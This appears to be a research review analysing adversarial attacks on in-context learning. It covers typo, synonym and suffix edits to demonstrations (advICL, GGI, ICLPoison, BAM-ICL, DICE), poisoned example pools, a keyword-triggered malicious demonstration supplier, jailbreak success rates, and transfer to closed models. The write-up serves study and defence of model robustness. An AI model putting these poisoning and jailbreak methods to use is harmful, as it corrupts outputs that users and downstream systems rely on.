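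The jailbreak tests of Zhou and colleagues show how the effect of adding demonstrations can be confused with the effect of editing them. Going from two demonstrations to four raised GGI's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 76.1% to 97.2%, but it also raised the success rate of harmful demonstrations without suffixes from 33.7% to 59.5%. On LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct, the plain demonstrations almost never worked with either number, while GGI's success rate rose from 28.6% to 62.0%, so the suffixes were essential on that model.

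### Holding something fixed

The usual experiment would help to separate these causes if it fixed the total number of edited words, for example at eight however long the prompt is, and the number of model runs for the search. If the ASR then stopped rising as demonstrations were added, the earlier increase came from having more edits or more attempts. If it kept rising, the attacker could be benefiting from a wider choice of places to edit, or the model could be relying more on its context.

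The second experiment alters a fixed number of demonstrations and adds only clean ones around them, so the attacker has the same text to edit at every prompt length. A rising success rate would point to greater reliance on the context, while a falling one would mean that the clean demonstrations weaken the effect of the altered ones. In both experiments, it would be best to score only queries that the model gets right at every length without an attack, so that changes in clean accuracy can't affect the result.

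*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* includes a version of the second test, using small transformers that learn linear functions from lists of numbers. Longer contexts could make the models more robust to a fixed number of altered examples, but robustness to a fixed *proportion* was about the same at every length. The researchers trained a separate model for each context length, whereas a language model's user adds examples to the prompt of a single model.

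The simplified one-step model from the discussion of gradients gives the same pattern. To move its prediction from ŷ to t, an attacker adds c copies of the query to each of k demonstrations. If those demonstrations all have the output y, the attacker needs

```
c = (N/k) · (t − ŷ) / ( η · y · ‖x‖² )
```

In the earlier example, with one altered demonstration out of four, c was 5. With one out of 40 it would be 50, and with ten out of 40 it would be 5 again, because c depends only on the proportion of demonstrations altered, k/N. As demonstrations are added, an attacker who can make edits of any size can still succeed by altering just one, but an attacker with a size limit eventually can't.

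For language models, the results of He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what one altered demonstration does among clean ones. They altered part of the pool of SST-2 examples and drew five at random for each query. With 10% of the pool altered, 59% of prompts should contain no altered demonstration. If those prompts kept the clean accuracy of 88.6%, the other 41% must have averaged about 57% to produce the reported overall accuracy of 75.6% with synonym edits. Four-fifths of that 41% would contain exactly one altered demonstration. The same calculation with 20% of the pool altered also gives 57%. So altering one demonstration in five seems to lower accuracy by about 30 points, and altering all five lowers it by 70. But every prompt had the same number of demonstrations, so the test can't show how quickly the damage fades as clean ones are added.

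Zhou and colleagues' defence adds clean demonstrations to an attacked prompt, which often restores some of the lost accuracy. But their attacker chose the suffixes without the clean demonstrations in the prompt. An attacker who expected this defence could tune the suffixes with clean demonstrations included.

Adding clean examples doesn't always dilute the effect of poisoned ones in fine-tuning, where training examples change the model's weights. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) kept 600 poisoned training examples and added clean ones, and found that the poison's effect could become stronger. The effect depended on the kind of clean data, and models trained with general instruction data almost never showed the planted behaviour. In-context learning may differ from fine-tuning here, but the result is a reason to test whether dilution works in prompts instead of assuming it does.

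### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

The attacks on text classification described so far used at most 12 demonstrations, and Qiu and colleagues' study of correct but harmful demonstrations used 32. People have started to use far more. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) describes work with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and even whole datasets, in one prompt.

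Extending the trends from eight demonstrations to 800 would be guesswork. Several of the attack success rates are already close to 100%, so they have little room to rise, and an attacker is much less likely to control every demonstration in a long prompt than in a short one.

A poisoned example pool is the more realistic case. If an attacker has altered 1% of the pool, a prompt with five randomly drawn demonstrations has a 5% chance of including an altered one, which would usually be a fifth of the demonstrations. With 500 demonstrations the chance is over 99%, but only about five of them will be altered. Whether adding demonstrations helps the attacker therefore depends on how much harm a 1% share does in a long prompt, and the experiments with 12 or fewer demonstrations can't measure that.

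## Do altered demonstrations work on other inputs and prompts?

An attacker who edits a shared prompt or a pool of examples needs the edits to work on unseen queries. The edits that advICL finds mostly fail to do this. Wang and colleagues tested them on LLaMA-7B in 2023 by placing new queries after demonstrations that advICL had altered for a different query. With eight demonstrations, accuracy on DBpedia fell from 78.6% to 52.7%, a relative loss of 33%. On RTE, it rose from 63.9% to 65.3%, a relative gain of 2%.

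The table compares these results with advICL's results on the query its edits were tuned to, and with the results of Transferable-advICL, which tunes one set of edits to 15 queries. All figures are LLaMA-7B's accuracy in per cent with eight demonstrations.

| | No attack | Edits tuned to this query | Edits tuned to one other query | Edits tuned to 15 other queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DBpedia** | 78.6 | 1.8 | 52.7 | 21.7 |
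| **TREC** | 59.4 | 5.4 | 54.3 | 29.7 |
| **SST-2** | 93.7 | 40.2 | 71.4 | 55.3 |
| **RTE** | 63.9 | 0.0 | 65.3 | 57.7 |

(The "this query" column comes from a separate experiment, where accuracy without an attack was up to about two points lower.)

On RTE, advICL could flip every correct answer when it knew the query, yet the same edits did nothing to other queries.

### How an attack can improve the answers

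advICL lowers the score of one query's correct label. On a task with two labels, that favours the other label, which is the right answer for many other queries. Suppose the edits push every RTE answer some way from "true" towards "false". Some statements that the model had correctly called true are now wrong, but some that it had wrongly called true are now right. If the two groups are about the same size, accuracy doesn't change.

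The second group can be large only if the model was making many mistakes before the attack. With clean demonstrations, LLaMA-7B got 36% of the RTE queries wrong but only 6% of the SST-2 queries, so a push could correct few answers on SST-2. The model lost 24% of its accuracy there under the transferred edits. With a single SST-2 demonstration, its accuracy was only 66.6% before the attack, and the transferred edits raised it to 72.0%. These results are consistent with the explanation, but it is still a guess because Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy for each label.

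### Tuning one set of edits to 15 queries

Transferable-advICL borrows an idea from image classification, where researchers had found single perturbations that fool a classifier on many images. It works like this:

1. The attacker randomly picks 15 queries that the model classifies correctly with the original demonstrations, and shuffles them.
2. They run advICL against the first query, starting from the current demonstrations.
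3. They test the result on all 15 queries. If accuracy over the whole set has fallen, they keep the new demonstrations. Otherwise they go back to the previous ones.
4. They do the same for the other 14 queries, then reshuffle and repeat, for three rounds in total.

The test in step 3 is what makes the edits general. Say the model currently gets 9 of the 15 queries right. If new edits fool one of those nine but repair two answers that were wrong, the model now gets 10 right, and the attacker discards the edits. (The pseudocode also keeps edits that leave accuracy unchanged.)

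Each demonstration has to stay similar both to its previous version and to the original. Without the comparison to the original, many small edits could add up to a large change. If an edit breaks either limit, the attacker undoes it and moves on to the next word.

The whole procedure takes at most 45 advICL searches for one prompt, no matter how many queries the prompt later serves.

With eight shots, the relative loss in accuracy on queries outside the set of 15 ranged from 10% on RTE to 72% on DBpedia. Wang and colleagues found that larger sets lowered accuracy further and made the results more consistent. More rounds also strengthened the attack, but the gains levelled off at around three.

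DBpedia has 14 categories, so the attacker's 15 queries include only about one article from each. The attack still removed most of the model's accuracy on DBpedia, so its edits can't have been specific to the wording of those 15 articles.

### Against chance, SST-2 looks much worse

The attack caused a relative loss in accuracy of 41% on SST-2 and 72% on DBpedia. These losses are hard to compare directly because a model that picks labels at random gets half the SST-2 queries right, but only one in 14 on DBpedia. On SST-2, falling from 93.7% to 50% would be a relative loss of 47%, so the attack brought the model close to random guessing. A loss above 47% would require the model to choose the wrong label more often than the right one.

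A fairer comparison counts only the accuracy above random guessing:

| | Relative loss | Accuracy of guessing | Loss of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DBpedia** | 72% | 7% | 80% |
| **TREC** | 50% | 17% | 70% |
| **SST-2** | 41% | 50% | 88% |
| **RTE** | 10% | 50% | 44% |

SST-2 moves from third place to first. RTE is still last, but the attack removed nearly half of the model's small advantage over guessing. The RTE figure is also the least certain, because it is based on a drop of only six points.

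The acceptance test may explain why SST-2 accuracy stopped falling near 50%. A random set of 15 reviews usually contains both positive and negative ones. Edits that push every answer towards "negative" can cause errors only on the positive reviews, which are about half the set. To lower accuracy further, the attacker would have to find edits that push answers towards "negative" on positive reviews and towards "positive" on negative ones.

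The attacker in ICLPoison alters each demonstration separately, without using the real queries, so all of He and colleagues' results measure transfer to new queries and new combinations of demonstrations.

### Reusing edits under a new template

An attacker who poisons a pool of examples may not know how a user will format them, so this attacker needs the same altered text to work in other templates. Someone who publishes a complete prompt has an easier problem, because they can run the search again for whatever template they use.

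He and colleagues tested reuse. They built their edits with an arrow between each input and its label, then replaced the arrow with a hyphen, or used "Q:" and "A:" instead. These are LLaMA-2-7B's accuracies on SST-2, in per cent:

| | Arrow (used to build the edits) | Hyphen | Q and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 88.6 | 92.5 | 90.3 |
| **Random labels** | 82.1 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| **Synonym edits** | 18.5 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
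| **Character edits** | 26.8 | 30.6 | 28.5 |
| **Suffixes** | 20.4 | 21.7 | 19.3 |

The attack was almost as effective with the other templates. The largest change was for character edits with the hyphen template, where accuracy under attack was 3.8 points higher, but clean accuracy was also 3.9 points higher. The attack's continued effectiveness is somewhat surprising, because the attacker chose the edits for their effect on the vector at the final arrow, and the other templates have no arrow. The disruption is therefore not specific to that symbol.

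The test covers only small changes to the prompt's format. It doesn't cover larger changes a real user might make, such as adding an instruction, renaming the labels or putting the whole prompt inside a chat template.

Wang and colleagues ran advICL again from scratch for their second SST-2 template, which contains only each sentence followed by its label, with no instruction and no "Review:" or "Sentiment:". With eight demonstrations, the attack lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 75.6% to 9.8%, Vicuna-7B's from 55.8% to 3.4% and GPT2-XL's from 49.8% to 2.0%. The attack success rate was higher than with the original template for all three models.

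The paper concludes that advICL "performs stably under different templates", which is true of the search method. The experiment didn't test whether typos chosen under one template would work under the other. The test may also have been easy, since GPT2-XL and Vicuna-7B had accuracy close to chance before the attack and probably favored many of their correct answers by small margins.

advICL's typos may not work as well with a new template as ICLPoison's edits did, because advICL stops as soon as the wrong label is ahead. That lead can be very small, and a new template could easily shift the scores by more. ICLPoison instead uses all five of its changes on every demonstration.

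### Moving suffixes to other demonstrations

Suffixes are easier to reuse than typos because the attacker can append them to any sentence. Zhou and colleagues took the suffixes that GGI had found with one set of demonstrations and added them to three other sets from SST-2 and three from Rotten Tomatoes, another collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They tested each set on queries from both collections and report high ASRs throughout. They also say that suffixes GGI had found on Rotten Tomatoes, such as "NULL" and "Remove", worked on SST-2.

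It is unclear what a "high" ASR means for the sentiment results, because the revised paper gives a formula for ASR only for jailbreaks. If the sentiment results use the measure that the earlier version seems to use, suffixes with no effect would score about 50%.

The main results may be a better guide to the size of the effect. One sentence in the paper can be read to mean that all the sentiment suffixes came from Rotten Tomatoes. If so, the earlier SST-2 results already measure transfer between datasets. With four shots, GGI reduced LLaMA3.1-8b's accuracy on negative reviews to 8.2% on SST-2, but only to 33.8% on Rotten Tomatoes, from 95.7%. With eight shots, accuracy fell to 0.0% on both datasets.

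Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 are very similar datasets. Both contain single sentences from film reviews, with the same labels, and SST-2's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes collection. The suffixes' transfer from Rotten Tomatoes to SST-2 shows that they don't depend on particular demonstrations, but not that they would work on product reviews, let alone on a task with different labels.

### Changing the order

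BAM-ICL should be more sensitive to the order of the demonstrations than the other attacks, because its budget depends on position. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report how much less effective the attack is when the order changes.

If shuffling the demonstrations only removes the learned budget's advantage over an equal one, ASR should fall by roughly 6 to 11 points. The drop could be larger, because a budget in the wrong places may be worse than an equal one, and because the attacker also chose each edit with the earlier demonstrations in a particular order.

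A test that shuffles the altered demonstrations would also have to shuffle the clean ones. Order alone can change a model's accuracy a great deal, so without this control the test couldn't show whether shuffling had weakened the attack or just made the prompt better or worse.

Shuffling is unlikely to do much against ICLPoison, which already works on random selections of demonstrations.

### When software picks the demonstrations

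In a retrieval system, the demonstrations change with the query, because the software searches a pool for the examples most similar to it. In the 2024 paper that proposed a defence called DARD, Yu and colleagues compared retrieved demonstrations with randomly selected ones on LLaMA-2-7B. Their three retrievers were BM25, which matches words, and SBERT and Instructor, which compare embeddings. They also ran three older attacks that edit the query instead of the demonstrations.

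These are the average ASRs over six datasets with eight shots, in per cent:

| | What changes | Random selection | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TextBugger** | Query | 53.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| **TextFooler** | Query | 55.7 | 52.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| **BERT-Attack** | Query | 67.7 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 59.8 |
| **advICL** | Demonstrations | 24.1 | 27.7 | 31.5 | 31.3 |

Retrieval made every query attack 3 to 8 points less successful and advICL 4 to 7 points more successful. Yu and colleagues explain the advICL result by suggesting that models rely heavily on demonstrations resembling the query. This explanation fits both results, since such demonstrations also supply relevant information when an attack alters the query.

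The increase for advICL is less certain than it looks from the averages. ASR rose on five of the six datasets but fell on SST-2, from 34% to between 26% and 28%. On TREC it rose from 19% to between 29% and 35%, and on MR, which is the Rotten Tomatoes collection under another name, it rose from 23% to between 25% and 29%.

The two collections of film reviews gave almost the same results with retrieval. They differed by 11 points with random selection, although clean accuracy was 92.7% on both. Yu and colleagues averaged the random selections over only three draws, so chance may explain much of that gap. An average increase of 4 to 7 points over six datasets is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

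kNN-ICL, which uses stored examples differently, did far worse against advICL, whose average ASR was 77%. It keeps a record of the model's output for each training example, finds the records closest to the model's output for the query, and adds their labels' votes to the model's own scores. The researchers suggest that edits to the demonstrations shift the model's outputs enough to change which records are closest.

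They also replaced half the examples in the pool with unrelated news sentences. This lowered accuracy by only 4% in relative terms with random selection, and by 5% to 6% with retrieval. LLaMA-2-7B seems able to ignore a lot of irrelevant text in its demonstrations, which makes it less likely that an arbitrary change would lower accuracy as much as the attacks do. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because advICL tries many edits on each query, while the news sentences were tried only once.

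In the retrieval experiments for advICL, the attacker made a new attack for each query, knowing the query and editing the demonstrations the retriever had already chosen. Someone who poisons a pool of demonstrations in advance can't be sure that the retriever will pick the altered ones.

An attacker with a narrow target may find it easier to get altered demonstrations into the prompt when a retriever selects them than when they are selected at random. If a pool of 10,000 reviews includes 50 of one brand, all altered by the attacker, a prompt with five randomly drawn reviews has only a 2.5% chance of containing an altered one. But if the query is about that brand, a retriever could fill the prompt with altered reviews. He and colleagues had this kind of attack in mind but tested only random selection. Yu and colleagues use retrievers, but the only pool they tamper with in advance is the one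 with the news sentences.

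## Do altered demonstrations work on other, larger and newer models?

Someone who poisons a shared set of demonstrations may not know which model will use it, and even if they know, they can't compute gradients on a closed model. They can instead build the edits on an open model and hope the same text misleads the target model. In the clearest test of this, from 2024, edits built on LLaMA-2-7B lowered that model's accuracy by 40 to 70 points and GPT-4's by only 4 to 16.

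### Repeating an attack or reusing its edits

Researchers can test an attack on several models by rerunning it on each one, which produces different edits each time, or by reusing one set of edits on all of them. Rerunning the attack shows that the search method works on many models, but only reusing the edits shows what an attacker could do to a model they can't run the search on.

Wang and colleagues repeated their advICL attack separately on GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B. By "transferability" they mean success on new queries, which they tested only on LLaMA-7B. Chu and colleagues cite them as showing that "adversarial in-context examples transfer well across different models", but the advICL experiments don't test transfer between models.

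Zhou and colleagues also use "transferability" loosely. They take GGI's success on LLaMA3.1-8b as a sign of "superior transferability", but their attacker has access to the gradients of each model it attacks. Their actual transfer tests move suffixes to other demonstrations and to another dataset.

### From LLaMA-2-7B to GPT-4

He and colleagues did reuse their edits. They built them on LLaMA-2-7B with ICLPoison, which disturbs a model's internal state, and put the altered demonstrations into prompts for other models. On SST-2, the other open models lost more than 30 points of accuracy. These are GPT-4's accuracies in per cent:

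| | Clean | Random labels | Synonym | Character | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |
| **CoLA** | 85.8 | 82.1 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| **Poem** | 72.4 | 63.8 | 56.7 | 60.9 | 57.1 |
| **Emo** | 84.9 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| **AG's News** | 90.4 | 87.3 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.7 |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of edit, GPT-4 lost 10 points and GPT-3.5 lost 13, while LLaMA-2-7B lost 55. Ten points is still a lot for a model that makes few mistakes. On SST-2, for example, synonym edits raised GPT-4's error rate from 4.9% to 18.5%. GPT-4 also lost more from the edits than from random labels, which lowered its score by about 4 points on average.

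Suffixes lowered GPT-4's score by 11 points on average, about as much as synonyms did. They carried over even though the search picks them as tokens from LLaMA-2-7B's vocabulary and GPT-4 divides text into different tokens.

He and colleagues' table gives little support for their claim that GPT-4 is particularly susceptible to character replacement. Character edits did the least damage on three of the five tasks. On the other two they did the most damage, but by only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

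Part of the gap between the models may come from how reliably they answer with one of the labels. If LLaMA-2-7B's very low scores are partly due to replies that weren't labels, a model that reliably gives a label would lose less accuracy, even if the edits confused it about the task just as much. The published accuracies don't distinguish wrong labels from replies that weren't labels.

### Why a small loss doesn't show that GPT-4 resists

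Let D(M, δ) be the accuracy that model M loses when an attacker makes the edits δ. An attacker with access to M looks for the edits with the largest D. An attacker with only a surrogate finds edits δ_S that work well on the surrogate, and for these all we know is

```
D(M, δ_S)  ≤  the largest D(M, δ) over all permitted edits δ
```

A surrogate test therefore gives a minimum for how vulnerable the target is. Here is an example with invented losses, in points of accuracy:

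| | Surrogate's loss | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Edit A** | 60 | 10 |
| **Edit B** | 40 | 15 |
| **Edit C** | 20 | 55 |

The attacker who searches on the surrogate picks edit A, which lowers the target's score by 10 points. Edit C would have lowered it by 55 points, but the attacker didn't try it on the target.

When He and colleagues built synonym edits directly on three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Falcon-7B and GPT-J-6B, the models lost 63 to 71 points on SST-2, about as much as LLaMA-2-7B, which lost 70. But they report that edits built on LLaMA-2-7B were less effective on other models. Models that were about as easy to attack directly as LLaMA-2-7B therefore looked more robust when tested with its edits.

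GPT-4's loss must be smaller for the same reason, though there may be other reasons too. He and colleagues suggest that its larger scale and the use of a surrogate both contribute. They also note that models smaller than LLaMA-2-7B seemed more vulnerable to the transferred edits and larger ones less so. But their open models have at most 7 billion parameters, so the larger models in this comparison are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were also trained differently. A fairer test of size would apply the same edits to several sizes of one model family and also attack each size directly.

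### From OPT to LLaMA 2, DeepSeek and GPT2-XL

Chu and colleagues describe three further tests of transfer, all in 2025 and all starting from an OPT model.

One test used BAM-ICL, a budgeted attack, to edit demonstrations on OPT-1.3B, then tried the edited demonstrations on OPT-13B and LLaMA 2. The paper reports only the drop in attack success rate, not the rate itself. With four demonstrations, the drop was 1 to 8 points on OPT-13B and 6 to 10 on LLaMA 2, depending on the dataset. It was smaller on OPT-13B in every comparison, which makes sense because the two OPT models have more in common.

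The falls are hard to interpret without the ASR they started from. If it was the one in the appendix for OPT-1.3B with a high budget, the transferred edits compare with directly built ones like this:

| | OPT-13B, edits from OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B, its own edits | LLaMA 2, edits from OPT-1.3B | LLaMA 2, its own edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | 46.9% | 42.9% | 41.8% | 43.3% |
| **AG's News** | 17.5% | 22.6% | 15.4% | 23.2% |
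| **OLID** | 33.3% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 33.2% |

On two of the three datasets, edits built on the smaller OPT model would then beat edits built for OPT-13B itself. This could happen because the search is greedy and can miss better edits. A simpler explanation is that Chu and colleagues, who say they transferred "selected" demonstrations, chose ones that had worked well on OPT-1.3B. If so, the starting ASR was higher than the one in the appendix, and the estimates in the table are too low for the selected demonstrations and are weak evidence about typical ones.

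They also sent altered SST-2 demonstrations to DeepSeek's chat service, which was running DeepSeek-V3. This model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, so it is far larger than any OPT model they attacked. They report "a similar ASR across models", but don't give the ASR, the number of queries or the size of the OPT model. With few queries, the ASR would be very uncertain. For example, if they had sent ten and four had succeeded, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%.

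Even a precise figure for DeepSeek-V3 would not explain why the edits worked. Some of BAM-ICL's edits leave a demonstration with the wrong label, and a more capable model might be easier to mislead with wrong labels, as text-davinci-002 was when Wei and colleagues flipped them. The edits could therefore succeed on DeepSeek-V3 because it learns from wrong examples, rather than because it shares a hidden weakness with OPT.

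In the remaining test, Chu and colleagues transferred a budget profile, which sets how much to change each demonstration, rather than the edits themselves. They learned the profile on OPT and applied it to GPT2-XL. With one edited token in each of four demonstrations, the ASR was 61% on OPT and 51% on GPT2-XL. With three tokens in each of eight, it was 99% and 97%. Reusing the profile lets the attacker skip the offline stage, but the attacker still needs gradients to compute the edits for GPT2-XL. The test also doesn't show whether the borrowed profile helped, because there are no GPT2-XL results with an equal budget for each demonstration or with a profile learned on GPT2-XL.

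These figures come from the table whose attack success rates are higher than those in the rest of the paper, which doesn't explain the difference. In the main results, BAM-ICL's success rate never exceeds 52.7%, even with 12 demonstrations. The gap could come from a larger total budget, a different OPT model or a different way of counting successes, but the 99% figure is a poor guide to how often the attack works.

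### Larger models under direct attack

The best evidence on size comes from the main experiment of Chu and colleagues, who ran BAM-ICL on four OPT models. The table below gives the ASRs, in per cent, with 12 demonstrations. The last row shows the stronger attack that edits all the demonstrations jointly.

| | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B | OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | 52.7 | 47.6 | 44.8 | 42.1 |
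| **AG's News** | 30.7 | 27.8 | 26.5 | 25.3 |
| **OLID** | 41.0 | 36.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| **SST-2, joint editing** | 74.7 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 62.3 |

The ASR falls slowly with each increase in model size. OPT-30B is 23 times as large as OPT-1.3B, and BAM-ICL's ASR is about a fifth lower on it. On SST-2, the ASR drops by an average of a little over 2 points per doubling in size. Joint editing still succeeds more than half the time on the largest model.

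Some of the decline could come from the attack's budget rather than the model. BAM-ICL can only insert words whose embeddings lie within a set distance (the budget) of the original word's embedding, and each model has its own embeddings. If Chu and colleagues used the same budget for every model size, it may have allowed fewer replacement words in some models than in others. Counting the permitted words for each model would show whether it did.

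Newer models of similar size were only a little harder to attack. With four demonstrations and a high budget, BAM-ICL's attack success rate on SST-2 was 48.1% for OPT-1.3B (2022) and 45.3% for LLaMA3.2-1B (2024).

GGI found a much bigger difference between generations, but only in short prompts. On negative Rotten Tomatoes reviews, these are the accuracies that Zhou and colleagues report before and after the attack:

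| | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OPT-6.7B** | 91.4 → 2.6 | 93.1 → 0.0 | 92.8 → 0.2 |
| **LLaMA-13B** | 84.8 → 31.7 | 92.1 → 2.4 | 91.9 → 0.0 |
| **LLaMA3.1-8b** | 91.9 → 87.8 | 95.7 → 33.8 | 91.4 → 0.0 |

With two demonstrations in the prompt, LLaMA3.1-8b was almost unaffected by the attack, but with eight it did no better than the other models. Testing only two would therefore overstate its robustness. The strength of the attack also matters, since LLaMA3.1-8b withstood keyboard typos but failed against GGI, a stronger attack.

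### Renamed variables in code

The same kind of attack works on programming tasks. *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical third-party tool that supplies helpful demonstrations until a chosen keyword appears in the code, then supplies altered ones. The attack, DICE, renames local variables in the demonstrations. It resembles advICL. The attacker ranks the variables by how much removing each one changes the model's output, collects up to 40 plausible new names for each, and tries them until the answer flips.

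Renaming a local variable doesn't change what a program does, so a function with a security flaw still has the flaw and its label stays correct. This avoids the problem with synonym swaps, which can make a demonstration's label wrong.

Ge and colleagues ran DICE directly on CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) and StarChat-β (16 billion). The table shows the results with five demonstrations. The first two tasks, spotting defective functions and deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, are scored by accuracy in per cent. The others are scored by BLEU, which here measures overlap with a reference answer.

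| | CodeLlama | StarChat-β |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect detection (accuracy)** | 64.3 → 25.8 | 60.3 → 14.6 |
| **Clone detection (accuracy)** | 79.1 → 29.1 | 83.9 → 19.1 |
| **Summarising Java (BLEU)** | 11.7 → 7.9 | 12.7 → 7.1 |
| **Translating Java to C# (BLEU)** | 61.0 → 23.2 | 58.5 → 47.3 |

The larger model did worse under attack on the first three tasks and much better on translation, so these results show no consistent benefit from size. (The published ASRs, 41% to 50% for classification with five demonstrations, are too low to match the accuracies. StarChat-β's fall on defect detection implies at least 76% by the usual definition.)

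To attack closed models, Ge and colleagues used CodeLlama to tune one set of renamings to several queries at once, then reused it on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and GPT-4-turbo. The models summarised Java or Python code, with one or three demonstrations in the prompt. In seven of the eight comparisons, scores fell by 3% to 13%, averaged across three measures of overlap with the reference summaries.

The exception was GPT-4-turbo with three demonstrations, where the fall was 24%. The paper's text reports this result for Python, but its table reports it for Java. The scores in the table's Java row give a fall of 24%, so the text is probably wrong. The tables also show signs of mistakes. For example, three scores for StarChat-β on Java reappear unchanged on Python for a different number of demonstrations.

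A correct summary can get a low overlap score because its style differs from the reference summary's, and demonstrations show the model which style to use. GPT-4-turbo's BLEU score on Java fell from 13.0 to 9.5 with three altered demonstrations, but it was only 7.5 with one clean demonstration. The attack may have removed some of the benefit of showing the model the preferred style without making its summaries less accurate.

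### Current frontier models

Nobody appears to have published an attack that optimises edits to demonstrations against a current frontier model. He et al. still highlighted GPT-4 in their April 2025 paper, and the newest large model in any of these transfer tests is DeepSeek-V3. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

Qiu and colleagues tested recent open models in May 2026, including Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5, and found the largest ones almost unaffected by altered film reviews. But they chose at random which demonstrations to replace and did not search for edits that would fool a particular model, so we can't infer from their results how those models would fare against GGI or advICL.

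The existing attacks would need some changes for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. advICL and GGI both measure the probability of a label immediately after the prompt. When a model reasons first, the label's probability depends on text the model hasn't written yet, so the attacker would have to sample many complete answers or target the opening of the reasoning.

A direct test on recent open models looks feasible, at least with reasoning switched off. The largest versions that Qiu and colleagues used have 27 and 31 billion parameters, about as many as OPT-30B. Anyone who can download the weights can compute the gradients that GGI needs.

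## Why does an unaltered query follow altered demonstrations?

One common explanation is that the model infers its task from the prompt, and the edits lead it to infer the wrong one. Another is that the edited tokens draw attention away from the text that matters. Both fit some of the attacks, but most of the evidence comes from experiments that changed the demonstrations in other ways. Some answers may also be so unstable that almost any change to the prompt would flip them.

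### Inferring the wrong task

The first explanation comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which proposes it to account for why in-context learning works at all. A model that has to predict the next sentence of a biography does better if it can tell that the document is a biography. Pretraining therefore teaches it to infer hidden properties of a text, which the paper calls concepts. A model given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" can use the same skill to infer that a nationality follows each name, and continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

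In words, the probability of an answer is an average of the answers that each possible task would give, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt. In symbols, with a sum in place of the paper's integral:

```
p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks t of  p(answer | t, prompt) · p(t | prompt)

p(t | prompt)  is proportional to  p(t) · p(prompt | t)
```

The second line is Bayes' rule, which gives a task more weight if it was likely to begin with or if it makes the text of the prompt likely.

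Suppose there are only two possible tasks, which start out equally likely. Task A gives the right answer to the query, and task B gives a wrong one. If each clean demonstration is three times as probable under A as under B, four of them make A 81 times as likely as B, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 99%. Now suppose an edit makes a demonstration only half as probable under A as under B. If one of the four demonstrations is edited, the odds in favor of A are 27 × 0.5, or 13.5 to 1, and the right answer still has a probability of 93%. If all four are edited, the odds are 1 to 16, and the probability falls to 6%. The effects of small edits multiply, which would help an attacker who can alter every demonstration.

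This explanation works well for edits that reverse a sentence's meaning. If "Wonderfully hilarious" is labeled negative, as in one of BAM-ICL's demonstrations, a task that maps praise to "negative" becomes more probable. The explanation works much less well for typos. Misspelling "River" as "Rievr" makes the prompt less probable, but by about the same factor whichever task the prompt is demonstrating, so the change should cancel out. The typo is not evidence that a footballer is an artist, and a model that did exact Bayesian inference should ignore it.

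Real models only approximate this kind of inference, and an attacker may be exploiting the errors. The theory can't explain much about those errors, because Xie and colleagues assume that the model reproduces its training distribution exactly, and their main result concerns the limit of infinitely many demonstrations. They also assume that the demonstrations come from the true task, which an attacker deliberately violates. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to large models, but an account of how models usually learn from a prompt need not hold for prompts selected because they make the model fail.

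More direct evidence shows that models can pick up a wrong rule from a few bad examples. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four small Qwen3 and Llama 3 models a task in which the demonstrations show the results of an unnamed arithmetic operation. They replaced one result with that of a different operation, such as multiplication where the others used addition. Across this and a second task, accuracy fell by 16 points on average, and it still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were right. When the change flipped a correct answer, the new answer usually followed the altered demonstration's rule (81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B).

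The researchers also decoded predictions from the models' intermediate layers, using prompts that asked for the rule itself. In the latest layer shown, one bad demonstration lowered the correct rule's probability from 53% to 39% and raised the wrong rule's from zero to 22%. The two rules compete, much as the Bayesian formula suggests. But this experiment changed only a demonstration's output, so it is closer to label flipping than to the attacks covered here.

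### Do the suffixes capture the model's attention?

In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues plot these weights for LLaMA-7B on a film-review prompt in the 2024 version of their paper on GGI, the attack that appends suffixes. The suffixes "NULL" and "Remove" in the altered demonstrations have the largest weights when the model produces its label.

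The abstract of that version presents the diverted attention as the cause of the wrong outputs, but the appendix that contains the plot calls it "a possible mechanism". The appendix shows only one example, and the researchers did not intervene on the attention to test whether it causes the wrong outputs.

A suffix can affect the answer only if some attention head reads from it, directly or through the tokens in between. The attacker chose these suffixes because they changed the answer, so some attention to them was inevitable. The large attention weights might cause the change, or the model might attend heavily to any out-of-place word at the end of a sentence. Appending random words that leave the answer unchanged would help distinguish the two. If those words drew just as much attention, the weights would explain little. A stronger test would block attention to the suffixes and check whether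 the right answer came back.

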